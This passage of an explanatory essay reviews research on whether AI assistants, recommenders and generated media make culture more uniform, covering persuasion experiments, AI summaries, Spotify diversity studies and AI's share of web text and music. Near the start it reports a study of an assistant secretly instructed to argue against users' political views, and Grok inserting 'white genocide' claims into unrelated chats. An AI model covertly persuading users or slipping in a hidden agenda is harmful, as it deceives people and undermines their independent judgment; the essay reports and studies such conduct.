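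The participants had also agreed to discuss politics for money. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search and voice features and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided the participants at random into three groups for the next eight weeks:

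- One group had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- Another used the assistant without those instructions.
- The last also used the unmodified assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with covert persuasion and 21 points with the open conversation. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though the 0.034 effect, measured across the full set of questions, just reached statistical significance.

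The covert assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to prompt it. Lack of exposure only partly explains the small effect, since the estimated effect on people who did receive the message was still just 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is a weak argument. The passages about basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open debate. Users of the covert assistant were also slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to recommend it.

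This fits the limited-effects tradition better than Hall's. Few people seem to have resisted the argument through an oppositional reading. They were asking about other things, and the assistant could not press its case without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Their control over the subject therefore protected them, and people give up that control when they ask a chatbot for political advice. Few do so at present. In one week of September 2026, requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

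Both experiments measured opinions on questions the researchers had chosen, so Gitlin's objection applies to them too. An assistant that never argued for anything could still influence which policies people consider realistic, and neither experiment would detect it.

### When a machine does the interpreting

Research on active audiences assumes that people encounter a work directly and interpret it themselves. AI assistants now do some of that interpretation first when they summarize an article, pick out the main points of a report or explain what a film was about. Audiences can still make any of Hall's three readings, but they are reading the summary instead of the original work.

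People often don't click through to a website when a search engine gives them an AI summary. The Pew Research Center examined the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1 percent of visits. Searches that produce summaries may need less reading anyway, so the summary may not account for the whole difference.

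Summaries can also change meaning in a consistent direction. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared nearly 5,000 AI summaries of scientific papers with the originals. AI summaries were almost five times as likely as summaries by human experts to generalize too broadly, for example by turning "the treatment helped these patients" into "the treatment helps patients". Newer models may do better, but readers who see only the summary cannot notice the change.

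People have always relied on others to interpret things for them, as the two-step flow describes. But Decatur had many opinion leaders, and they knew the women they advised, so one leader's strange interpretation did not reach the whole town. A few companies now supply assistants to hundreds of millions of people. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. Users noticed because the subject was so out of place, but a slant in the summary of a long report would be much harder to spot.

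Adorno and Horkheimer came close to the worry about delegated interpretation, but the studios they described interpreted only their own films for viewers. An AI assistant can interpret anyone's work, including criticism of the studios. Independent works could then stay as varied as ever while different groups of people understood them in much the same way. The culture industry thesis does not predict that combination, so delegated interpretation may count as new.

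The effect could also go the other way, because a user can ask an assistant how a trade unionist would read the budget, and then how a banker would. Researchers could use Morley's method to find out which happens. They could show a program to some groups of bank managers and shop stewards, give others an AI summary of it, and compare how much the two occupations disagree. If they disagreed less after reading the summary, the assistant would have done some of the interpreting that used to divide them. If they disagreed as much either way, people would be interpreting the summary for themselves, as Morley's groups did with *Nationwide*.

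## Whether mass media, streaming and recommendation made culture more uniform

Adorno and Horkheimer thought that programs, songs and films had become more alike. That could be true even if different audiences interpret the same program differently. Researchers have tested the claim with counts since the 1970s, and their results depend a good deal on what they counted.

### How to measure variety

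Suppose a radio station plays several genres, and genre *i* takes up a share *p*ᵢ of its airtime. The effective number of genres is

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict the genre of the next song. Taking the exponential converts it into an effective number of genres, *D*. If two genres each have half the airtime, *D* is 2, but if one of them has 90 percent, *D* is only about 1.4, because the other adds little variety. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity.

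Economists often use the Herfindahl index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares:

*H* = Σ *s*ᵢ²

A monopoly has an *H* of 1, and *n* firms of equal size have an *H* of 1/*n*, so 1/*H* is an effective number of firms. Many studies of the record business report only the combined share of the four largest companies, which can hide differences in concentration. For example, four companies might make 81 percent of sales, with tiny labels making the rest. If the four are the same size, *H* is about 0.16, equivalent to six equal firms. If one has 60 percent and the other three have 7 percent each, *H* is about 0.37, equivalent to fewer than three.

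The number of firms is distinct from the variety of what they sell. Individual diversity, the variety within one person's listening, is also distinct from aggregate diversity, the variety across a whole population. Suppose four people each split their listening equally between jazz and rock, and an app then steers each of them toward a different genre. If they listen only to that genre, individual diversity falls from two genres to one, while aggregate diversity rises from two to four.

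| | Effective genres per person | Effective genres in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone divides their time between jazz and rock | 2 | 2 |
| One person hears only jazz, one only rock, one only folk and one only rap | 1 | 4 |

Each person's listening can become narrower while the group's becomes broader, or the reverse can happen. The first change would worry someone who fears narrow minds but please someone who fears a uniform culture. A report that an app "reduced diversity" therefore means little until we know whether it refers to the diversity of each person's listening or of the group's.

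These formulas also ignore how similar the categories are. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) points out that a listener who alternates between two Beatles songs scores the same as one who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. Researchers can also raise the score by dividing rock into ten subgenres, even if people listen to the same songs.

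### Fewer record companies, but not always less variety

According to the culture industry thesis, concentrated ownership makes works more alike. Peterson and Berger (1975), in *Cycles in Symbol Production*, tested this on 26 years of American popular music and found that music was less varied when a few companies dominated the market. Concentration built up slowly and then gave way to a short burst of competition and variety, as in the 1950s, when small labels released much of the early rock and roll. The market changed before the music did, which suggests that competition led to variety, but something else, such as a new generation of teenage buyers, could have caused both.

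This supports Adorno's claim that large firms preserve a formula, but goes against his expectation that it would last. The link between market concentration and reduced variety then weakened. *Lecture 3*, course notes from the University of North Carolina Wilmington, puts the four largest companies' share of American pop singles at 46.5 percent in 1969 and 81 percent in 1990. When Robert Burnett and Paul Lopes repeated the analysis with data from the 1980s, they did not find the loss of variety that Peterson and Berger's theory predicted.

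One explanation is that the companies had bought small labels or signed distribution deals with them, and let them choose their own artists. Dowd (2004), in *Concentration and Diversity Revisited*, calls this the "open system" account and contrasts it with the "cyclical" one. This account fits Miège's observation that a publisher who can't predict hits has a reason to issue many different works. A company can own most of the market and still sell varied works, as long as it doesn't make every decision centrally.

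### Did songs become more alike?

Two large studies of recordings seem to contradict each other. Serrà, Corral and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music*, analyzed 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010. They coded each beat by its combination of notes and by its timbre, or sound quality. The same note combinations stayed common for fifty years, and their frequency rankings in any two years were almost identical (an average correlation of 0.97). But the transitions between them became more restricted. The chance that two combinations linked to a third were also linked to each other fell from about 0.65 to 0.45, which Serrà and colleagues interpret as songs keeping to fewer, more conventional paths. From 1965 onward, common timbres also became more common and rare ones rarer.

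In *The Evolution of Popular Music*, Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015) analysed 30-second clips of 17,094 songs that reached the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, between 1960 and 2010. They used software to measure each clip's chord changes and timbres and to sort the songs into 13 styles. On the measures that changed most, variety fell to a low around 1984, when drum machines and loud guitars dominated the charts, then rose to a peak in the early 2000s. Mauch and colleagues cite Adorno for the theory that concentrated ownership steadily reduces variety, and they reject it for the charts. Variety recovered in the late 1980s while the biggest companies' share of singles was still high.

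The studies reached different results partly because they used different songs. Serrà and colleagues drew on a broad collection that included many recordings few people bought, while Mauch and colleagues looked only at commercial successes. The studies also measured different things. The number of popular styles can rise while the songs within each style draw on fewer sounds.

*Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music* (Parmer and Ahn, 2019) helps to separate these explanations by comparing Billboard hits with random samples from the collection that Serrà and colleagues had used. Hits were no more alike in pitch or rhythm than they had been 50 years earlier, though they had become more alike in loudness. This agrees with Mauch and colleagues and suggests that the choice of songs was not the whole reason for the disagreement. Hits also stayed closer to average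 complexity than other songs did, so the market seems to favor moderate complexity, as Adorno would have expected.

These findings don't test everything Adorno said. He thought songs were already standardized in 1941, before any of these data begin, so a flat trend could mean that they stayed that way. The near-constant ranking of note combinations doesn't necessarily support his claim that the standard froze. Serrà and colleagues found that the frequencies of these combinations follow a pattern much like that of words in a language. The most common English words have stayed largely the same for centuries, yet English novels still differ from one another. A 30-second clip also can't show whether a song has the 32-bar chorus that Adorno described.

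The rise of rap is stronger evidence against the culture industry thesis, which allows outsiders to succeed only as exceptions that leave the rules in place. Rap came from the South Bronx in the 1970s, often did without recognizable chords, and became the largest single style in the charts. Mauch and colleagues call its rise the most important event in the musical structure of the charts over the fifty years they studied, and it largely explains why variety recovered.

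Hollywood fits the thesis better. In 2022 the psychologist Adam Mastroianni counted how many of each year's 20 highest-grossing films in the United States were sequels, remakes or other additions to an existing series. The share was about a quarter until 2000 and more than half in every year after 2010. Blockbusters cost far more to make than songs, so studios have a stronger reason to avoid risk. But the count covers only the biggest films, and a sequel can be more original than a film with new characters and an old plot.

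### People copying people

Audiences can also concentrate on a few works without any company steering them. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment in which 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the song and band names. The others were split into eight separate "worlds" and could also see how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

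In all eight worlds, downloads were spread less equally across songs than when people chose independently. The inequality grew when Salganik and colleagues listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. The hits also differed from world to world. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere.

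These results partly support Adorno's belief that plugging could make a hit of any song that met the minimum requirements. In 2008, Salganik and Watts ran a follow-up that was closer to plugging. They secretly reversed the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Many songs then gained or lost popularity in line with the false counts, but listeners' own tastes limited the effect, and the best songs recovered in time. People also downloaded fewer songs overall.

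When people in the original experiment saw the counts in a grid, no studio, advertiser or ranking algorithm was involved. Some convergence comes from people's interest in what others like. This matters for AI because research on whether software makes culture more uniform has to separate that convergence from the software's own effect.

### What recommenders do to variety

In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar explained how a recommender could broaden the range of products each person buys while narrowing the range people buy as a group. Many recommenders learn from past sales, so they can't suggest a product that hardly anyone has bought, however good it is. They introduce people to products that are new to them, but they tend to introduce similar people to the same ones.

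The newest test of the idea produced different results for shopping and music. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from the records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm and simulated two further years. Each simulated choice had a fixed chance of coming from the recommender's top 20. Otherwise, the simulated person chose from what was popular, what they had chosen before and a few random items. Barlacchi and colleagues retrained the recommender on the results every month, tried eight algorithms and varied the chance of following a recommendation from zero to 100 percent.

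They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are equally popular and approaches 1 when all consumption goes to a single item. In the Amazon simulation, most algorithms concentrated purchases on fewer products. The most extreme raised the coefficient from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did, and three of the eight more than doubled the overlap between different people's purchases. The effects were much milder in music, where the overlap rose by 15 percent at most and one algorithm slightly reduced it. The music data had far more items (9,254 artists, compared with 1,448 products) and far less overlap between people to begin with.

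The choice of algorithm also matters. In an earlier simulation of shopping, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), aggregate diversity fell by up to 28 percent with one algorithm. With the most accurate algorithm, individual diversity rose the most, and aggregate diversity ended near its starting level if everyone followed the recommendations. A company may not have to give up accuracy to preserve variety.

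Barlacchi and colleagues also report that individual diversity fell month after month, and conclude that the broadening others have found is temporary. The decline is weak evidence for this because it occurred at every level of reliance on the recommender, including none. The recommender therefore can't be its main cause. A more likely cause is the simulated people's habit of returning to earlier choices. The measure is also a poor guide to breadth, because it records only how evenly people spread their consumption over the items they have tried. Someone who plays two songs ten times each scores the same as someone who plays two hundred songs ten times each.

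Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, used a better standard of comparison. They gave 100 simulated users fixed tastes and worked out what each would choose with perfect recommendations. Even then, users with similar tastes would make many of the same choices, so only overlap beyond that level counts as harmful. This excess was small and soon faded when an algorithm trained once. When it retrained repeatedly on choices it had already influenced, the excess kept growing, with no matching gain in how well the choices suited users. Users whose choices had converged most with those of their nearest match tended to benefit least.

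A recommendation system can make culture more uniform without anyone wanting it to, because it treats choices influenced by its own suggestions as evidence of people's tastes. But this result comes from a model in which tastes never change and every user picks exactly one item at each step, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect is on a real service.

### Evidence from Spotify

Anderson and colleagues studied the listening records of more than 100 million Spotify users. They mapped songs so that those appearing in the same user-made playlists were close together, and treated a person's taste as more diverse if their songs were farther apart on the map. They then compared music that people chose themselves with music that Spotify chose, using only paying subscribers because Spotify limits what free users can choose. Almost everyone's listening was more diverse when they chose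 the music themselves. People whose taste broadened over a year also shifted toward their own playlists and away from Spotify's selections.

This doesn't show that the software narrowed anyone's taste, because people may put on an automatic playlist when they want more of the same. Anderson and colleagues also counted charts and playlists made by Spotify's editors as Spotify's selections, so their comparison is not strictly between people and algorithms. They also cite Datta and colleagues, who found that people listened to more music, and more varied music, once they started using streaming services. Streaming can therefore broaden a person's listening overall even if automatic playlists are the least varied part of it.

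The commercial findings fit poorly with the older critique. Among equally active users, those with broad tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify within a year, and free users with broad tastes were up to 35 points more likely to start paying. If variety itself keeps people subscribing, the company has a reason to encourage it. But the link may not be causal, since enthusiasts may both explore more and stay longer.

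*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives better evidence about cause because it reports an experiment. For two weeks in 2019, 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there saw a row of ten suggested podcasts. Some subscribers got podcasts chosen to suit their taste in music, while the rest got those most popular with people of their age, sex and country.

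| Effect of personalized suggestions | Change |
|---|---|
| Podcasts played per person | +28.90% |
| Individual diversity, among people who played any podcast (entropy of categories) | −11.51% |
| Difference between listeners' mixes of categories | +5.96% |

Personalization also drew in people who would otherwise have played nothing, so the figure for individual diversity is not a clean causal estimate. For those who would have listened either way, Holtz and colleagues estimate that entropy fell by 0.07, or about 7 percent fewer effective categories. Individual diversity was also 3.31 percent lower for podcasts that people found elsewhere in the app, so the suggestions may have affected what people looked for on their own.

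Listeners thus became narrower individually and more different from one another, as in the worked example. Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar had found the opposite in a field experiment on sales, where recommendations left individual diversity the same or higher and reduced aggregate diversity. Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict to different algorithms and settings, and to the fact that they counted categories while Lee and Hosanagar counted products. The baseline probably matters too. Holtz and colleagues compared personalized suggestions with a popularity list that showed everyone in a group the same ten podcasts, and almost any personalization will spread people out by comparison. Lee and Hosanagar compared shoppers who were given recommendations with shoppers who found things for themselves.

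### Does streaming make countries sound the same?

A worldwide service could still erase differences between countries. Fernando Ferreira and Joel Waldfogel studied the period before streaming, using pop charts from 22 countries from 1960 to 2007. Listeners favored music from their own country throughout, and this preference grew sharply in the last decade of the data, as the internet made foreign music easier to get.

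Pablo Bello and David Garcia (2021) found that the divergence continued on Spotify. They compared charts in 39 countries over four years. From 2017, more songs, artists and record labels reached the charts, and the countries' charts grew less alike. This is strong evidence against the fear that everyone would end up listening to the same few American stars. It is weaker evidence about how the music sounds, because a Polish rap hit and an Italian one count as different songs even if they share a beat. Adorno would have called the difference in language pseudo-individualization. Charts alone can't settle that objection, but applying Mauch and colleagues' method to each country's hits would help a great deal.

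### What an AI effect would have to exceed

The older critics were right that markets can favor the familiar and that popular works attract more attention because they are already popular. But they expected variety to shrink steadily as ownership became concentrated, and in American hit songs it fell and then recovered. Chart variety took roughly twenty years to climb from its low around 1984 to its peak, so a decline over the first few years of generative AI could also be temporary and would not by itself show that AI is making culture uniform.

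The starting date of a comparison also matters, because the big studies of recordings stop around 2010, before streaming and ranked feeds became the usual way to find music. Researchers who compared songs from 2010 with songs from 2026 might blame language and music models for changes that recommenders had already caused. They would do better to extend the old measurements year by year, with the same methods, and look for a break in the trend after 2022.

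An AI system should count as amplifying the effect of recommenders only if it changes diversity more, or for longer, than a recommender offered to similar people in the same setting. Personalized podcast suggestions changed individual and aggregate diversity by roughly 6 to 12 percent in two weeks, in opposite directions. An AI system that changed diversity by a similar amount would be doing what recommenders already do.

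Whether variety recovers after a fall may be the most useful thing to watch. Rock and roll and rap both reached the charts with the help of small labels, and both made the charts more varied. If new styles from outside the large companies keep reaching the charts as often as they used to, a temporary fall in variety should worry us much less. If they stop, even though making and distributing music has never been cheaper, the cycle that Peterson and Berger described would no longer be restoring variety.

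## What changes when machines make the works as well as choose them

The recommenders in these studies could only choose among works that people had already made. Every podcast Spotify suggested existed because somebody had thought it worth recording, and such judgments limit which works exist before any ranking begins. A generative model can produce works without anyone making that judgment.

### From choosing works to making them

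In the earlier example of Ana, who repairs bicycles, the feed could show her an insult to cyclists only if someone had written one. A company with a generator could generate one about the cycle path outside her house. Adding generated works to the existing ones can raise the best score the company can find for her, and cannot lower it. But the score measures what the company wants from Ana, so a higher score may not benefit her.

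Making another work also becomes nearly free. Suppose a song earns $0.004 per play. A song that costs $2,000 to record needs 500,000 plays to break even, so its maker has to guess what a large audience will like. A song that costs $0.04 to generate needs only ten. Its maker can upload thousands of songs with little concern for quality, or tailor each one to a single listener who might play it ten times.

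Sahoo distinguishes three ways in which AI could push people out of culture. In production displacement, AI works win attention because they are cheaper and more personal, so human creators lose income and reach. In selection displacement, software determines which works spread. In participation displacement, AI companions or tutors, for example, replace the people with whom someone would otherwise discuss their values. Production displacement requires AI that generates works, whereas a recommender alone can cause selection displacement.

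People often confuse three measures of machines' role in culture: AI's share of the works, its share of attention, and the share of choices that machines make. Imagine a music service where AI made half the songs, listeners spend 1 percent of their time on those songs, and software picks 80 percent of everything they hear. Depending on the measure used, someone could describe that service as half artificial, almost entirely human, or mostly run by machines.

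### How much of the web AI has written

The main studies of AI text take pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and run them through detectors, programs that estimate from patterns in the wording whether a model wrote a text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, checked 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026 and found signs that AI had written or substantially edited 10 percent of them. Many of the 10,000 pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages published since its release, the share was over a third.

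A May 2026 analysis by the marketing agency Graphite covered 55,400 English pages dated January 2020 to March 2026, and included only articles and listicles, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*. AI generated most of the text in 35.9 percent of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and in 48 percent within two years. The share has stayed near half since early 2025.

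The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), gives a higher figure than Pew for the web as a whole. It sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, and estimates that about 24 percent of pages in the latest crawl contained text that AI had written or edited. For English pages alone, the estimate is 32.8 percent, more than three times Pew's.

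Both teams used the same detector, but Visokay and colleagues added another for English pages and corrected for the mistakes of both. If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of human pages and catches a share *s* of AI pages, then

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The detector flagged about 1 percent of Pew's .com pages from before ChatGPT, which must nearly all be false alarms. On a standard set of test texts, it caught 72 percent of AI writing. Correcting for both error rates raises Pew's 10 percent to about 13 percent, which closes little of the gap. The teams probably also used different thresholds for calling a page AI-written. At Visokay and colleagues' threshold, the detector flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022, so it was less strict and may have caught more lightly edited text. Any citation of either figure should state what was counted as AI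 writing.

The studies also report different trends. Graphite found that AI's share of new articles is level, while Visokay and colleagues found that its share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year since. Both can be right, because AI's share of all pages can rise while its share of new pages stays the same. Suppose AI wrote 10 percent of the pages on the web, site owners replace a fifth of all pages each year, and AI writes half of the replacements. AI's share of all pages would then rise to 18 percent after one year and about 24 percent after two.

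In that example each year's rise is smaller than the last, so AI writing a steady half of new articles can't explain why growth sped up. The extra growth may come from other kinds of pages, such as shop listings and small-business websites. Visokay and colleagues found most of the increase on sites that few others link to, like those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. AI text appeared on 27.5 percent of pages on these sites, compared with 11.6 percent on the several hundred most central domains, which include the Internet Archive and the *Financial Times*. The share was about 6 percent on .gov and .edu sites and 29.5 percent on .com sites.

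AI's share of what people read is therefore probably lower than its share of pages, but it isn't negligible. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) judged whole sites by checking 15 pages from each, which reduces the effect of a detector's mistakes on any one page. Machines had written most of the text on 20.9 percent of the sites archived between January and July 2026, and on 13.6 percent of the sites that Bing returned for 10,000 how-to searches in 2025. About two-thirds of those searches had at least one such site in their top 20 results. The dates differ, so the gap between the two percentages doesn't show that Bing filters these sites out.

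None of these studies counts what chatbots write in private conversations. By July 2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and most of its replies had only one reader. If those replies count as works, the web studies miss much of the AI text that people read.

### Many uploads, few listeners

Music services publish figures for both uploads and listening, and the difference between the two is very large. *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026) reports Apple's figures, and *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports those of the French service Deezer.

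| Service | Fully AI-made share of uploads | Share of listening |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Music | More than a third each month | Less than 0.5% |
| Deezer | More than half on peak days | 1 to 3% |

Deezer identifies AI tracks with its own detector and found that up to 85 percent of their plays in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still holds and the listening figure includes fraud, real people's plays of AI tracks make up as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all plays, which is close to Apple's figure.

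Comparing AI music's share of uploads with its share of listening exaggerates how unpopular it is, because uploads are new and much of what people play is old. Most human tracks also get few plays. The data company Luminate found that about 86 percent of all tracks on streaming services had 1,000 plays or fewer in 2023. A fairer test would compare AI and human tracks by unknown artists uploaded in the same month.

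Streaming services' rules also limit how much people listen to AI music. Deezer removes the AI-generated tracks it detects from its recommendations, more than 42 million of them between January 2025 and August 2026. Spotify now labels the profiles of fully AI-generated artists as "AI Personas" and also keeps their music out of recommendations, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026). In these cases the machine's choices protect human musicians, so having machines make more of the choices can lower AI music's share of attention.

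Spotify said in October that it had excluded more than 50 million tracks from recommendations during 2026. It classes these tracks as spam or "slop", according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026). The number is not a count of AI music, since people can also upload spam made without AI.

AI-made music can reach many people even when it makes up a small share of listening. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 57 percent of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-made track in their playlists. In a separate survey across eight countries, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. One track among hundreds is not much, but most people seem not to know when they have one. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 97 percent of people failed to tell two AI songs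 from a human one.

If listeners can't tell AI music from human music, sound alone doesn't explain why AI music has so few fans. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) suggests that people fall in love with artists as well as songs. That attachment would protect famous musicians much better than those who write background music.

Results for video have been less consistent. OpenAI launched Sora, an app with a feed made entirely of AI videos, in September 2025, days after Meta introduced a similar feed called Vibes. Barmack wrote in August 2026 that not many people had wanted to watch Sora's videos, though his earlier column on very short AI-made serials in China concluded that audiences there do watch AI actors. AI clips may do better mixed in with other videos. When the software company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account in late 2025, it classed 104 of the first 500 short videos it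 was shown as AI slop. One account can't establish what everyone sees, but YouTube's ranking had shown those clips to a viewer who hadn't asked for them.

### Background music before AI

Streaming services used cheap, anonymous music before AI models could produce it. In *Mood Machine* (2025), the journalist Liz Pelly describes a Spotify program called Perfect Fit Content, in which production companies supplied background music on better terms for Spotify than ordinary recordings. By 2023, more than 150 playlists, including "Deep Focus" and "Cocktail Jazz", consisted almost entirely of this music. Musicians often recorded many tracks in one session, for a flat fee and under invented names. The Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* reported in 2024 that a single composer, Johan Röhr, had used more than 650 names and received about 15 billion plays.

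The arrangement depends on listeners who want something to study or sleep to and don't mind who made it. Spotify could fill those playlists with cheaper music because it controlled them, so curation had already weakened musicians' position before AI-generated music arrived. Adorno would have recognized the interchangeable tracks, but he thought the industry had to plug a song until people knew it. This music isn't promoted that way and works best when listeners don't notice it.

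Generating music with a model eliminates the flat fee and the afternoon in the studio. It also eliminates the composer, who could have asked for more money, added an odd chord out of boredom, or declined the job. Spotify has said that it licenses background music and does not make it, but it may soon be closer to production. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026) reports that the company is considering charging $4 to $5 a month for a tool that would let listeners make their own versions of songs.

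### Why fees can fall before audiences do

Streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to plays. If AI tracks get 0.5 percent of plays, they receive at most $5 of every $1,000 in the pool. On that evidence, AI has hardly reduced musicians' income from streaming.

Fees for commissioned work can fall much further, because they depend on what the buyer could get elsewhere. Suppose a company would pay a musician up to $300 for a background track. If it could instead spend $1 on a generated track that it considers worth $280, it would gain $279. It will then pay the musician no more than $21, since at any higher price the generated track is the better deal. If the musician accepts, a person still makes the track and AI's share of attention stays at zero, but most of the fee is gone. A singer with devoted fans is in a stronger position, because the company can't get those fans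 by using a generated track.

Early evidence from freelance work fits this pattern. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers on the website Upwork in the most exposed occupations, such as copy editing, got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less. These losses were modest, but they came within months and from models much weaker than today's.

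Projections for music are far larger. Wendel cites a study for CISAC, a federation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. The study estimated that nearly 25 percent of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, would be at risk by 2028. CISAC has an interest in a high number, Deezer took part in the study, and revenue "at risk" may not be lost. AI music accounts for 3 percent of plays or less, so streaming would have to change very quickly for the projection to come true.

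Creators have sometimes influenced culture by refusing to work. In August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records, because jukeboxes and radio stations were replacing live bands with records. Record companies got by on old recordings and singers backed by choirs, but by November 1944 all the major ones had agreed to pay into a fund for musicians. In 2023 Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI.

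A record company with a good music model could have released new dance tunes throughout the 1942 strike. The union would still have had some power, since audiences wanted Harry James and Benny Goodman in particular, but its less famous members would have had very little. Refusing to contribute is also harder when models learn from existing recordings, because a musician who turns down a commission may already have helped to train the model used instead.

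Kulveit and colleagues argue that systems stay partly aligned with people because they need people's labor. The strikes show how this works in culture, and the example of the $21 fee shows how the effect could weaken well before audiences move to AI works. Income, fees and strike outcomes may therefore give an earlier warning than play counts.

### Sahoo's index of human influence

Sahoo proposes to track all this with a Cultural Human Influence Index, a weighted average of four parts for each country or region:

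*I* = *w*₁*P* + *w*₂*S* + *w*₃*R* + *w*₄*D*

The weights add up to 1, and citizens' assemblies would choose them. Each part runs from 0 to 1.

| Part | Formula | Meaning of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Production | *P* = 1 − Σ *a*ᵢ*A*ᵢ | *A*ᵢ is AI works' share of attention in a field such as music, and *a*ᵢ is the weight of that field |
| Selection | *S* = Σ *r*ⱼ*H*ⱼ / Σ *r*ⱼ | *H*ⱼ is the share of choices in a channel that people meaningfully oversee, and *r*ⱼ is the channel's reach |
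| Participation | *R* = *h* / (*h* + *m*) | *h* is social time spent with people, and *m* is social time spent with AI |
| Diversity | *D* = min(1, *E*ₘ / *E*ₕ) | *E*ₘ is the entropy of AI works across languages, styles and values, and *E*ₕ is the entropy of human works |

Sahoo doesn't calculate any values, but Apple's figures allow a rough estimate for fully AI-made music. Such music gets less than 0.5 percent of listening, so *P* would be above 0.995, even though AI makes more than a third of new uploads. Basing *P* on attention is sensible, because a song that nobody plays has little influence. But *P* would stay near 1 even if musicians' fees collapsed.

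Other parts could be misleading. *R* falls when someone adds an hour with a chatbot without spending less time with friends. *D* can rise because human culture has become narrower. For example, if AI works have an entropy of 1.5, *D* rises from 0.75 to 0.94 when the entropy of human works falls from 2.0 to 1.6. Sahoo acknowledges that the human baseline may shift and would have the assemblies recalibrate the minimum acceptable value of *D*.

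An average can hide a collapse in one part, so Sahoo would also require a review whenever any part fell by more than a set number of points within a year. This safeguard is useful against sudden change but weaker against the slow decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since a part that loses slightly less than the limit every year never triggers a review.

The index also measures whether people are involved in culture, not whether culture serves them. In 1940s Hollywood, people made and chose every film and discussed it with other people, so *P*, *S* and *R* would all have been 1, yet Adorno and Horkheimer thought this culture served its audience very badly. A high index therefore couldn't show that the public had any influence, though a falling one could show that people were losing it.

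### Mass production or something else

Most of the AI works in these counts look like cheaper mass production. People upload large numbers of similar tracks or pages and hope that a few earn something, much as the owners of background music did with hired musicians. This part of the AI claim therefore describes an older mechanism that AI amplifies by lowering costs.

Generating works for one person could be a new mechanism, because it doesn't need the large market that led Adorno's producers to standardize. It could give each person works that differ in structure as well as surface detail, which the older theory does not predict. But personalized works may still share the same structure, like the bedtime stories in the earlier example.

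Swapping stories between children would help to settle whether personalization goes deeper than the details. Researchers could ask several hundred families what their children enjoy and have a model write a series of stories for each child. Half the families would get their own child's series. The other half would get a series written for another child of the same age, with the names, towns and pets changed to fit. No family would know which kind it had. If the children with swapped stories asked for them as often as the other children asked for theirs, the personalization would go no deeper than the details, and the generator would be doing the work of Adorno's culture industry at much lower cost. If the children with swapped stories lost interest while the others kept asking for theirs, the model would be supplying something that mass production can't.

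Streaming companies could look for the same difference in their listening data once people can generate their own music. If AI music is just cheaper mass production, most listening to it should go to tracks that many people share. If a growing share went to tracks with only one listener, and those listeners came back to them months later, the need for a large audience would no longer be shaping what they heard.

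## Whether language models make writing and ideas more alike

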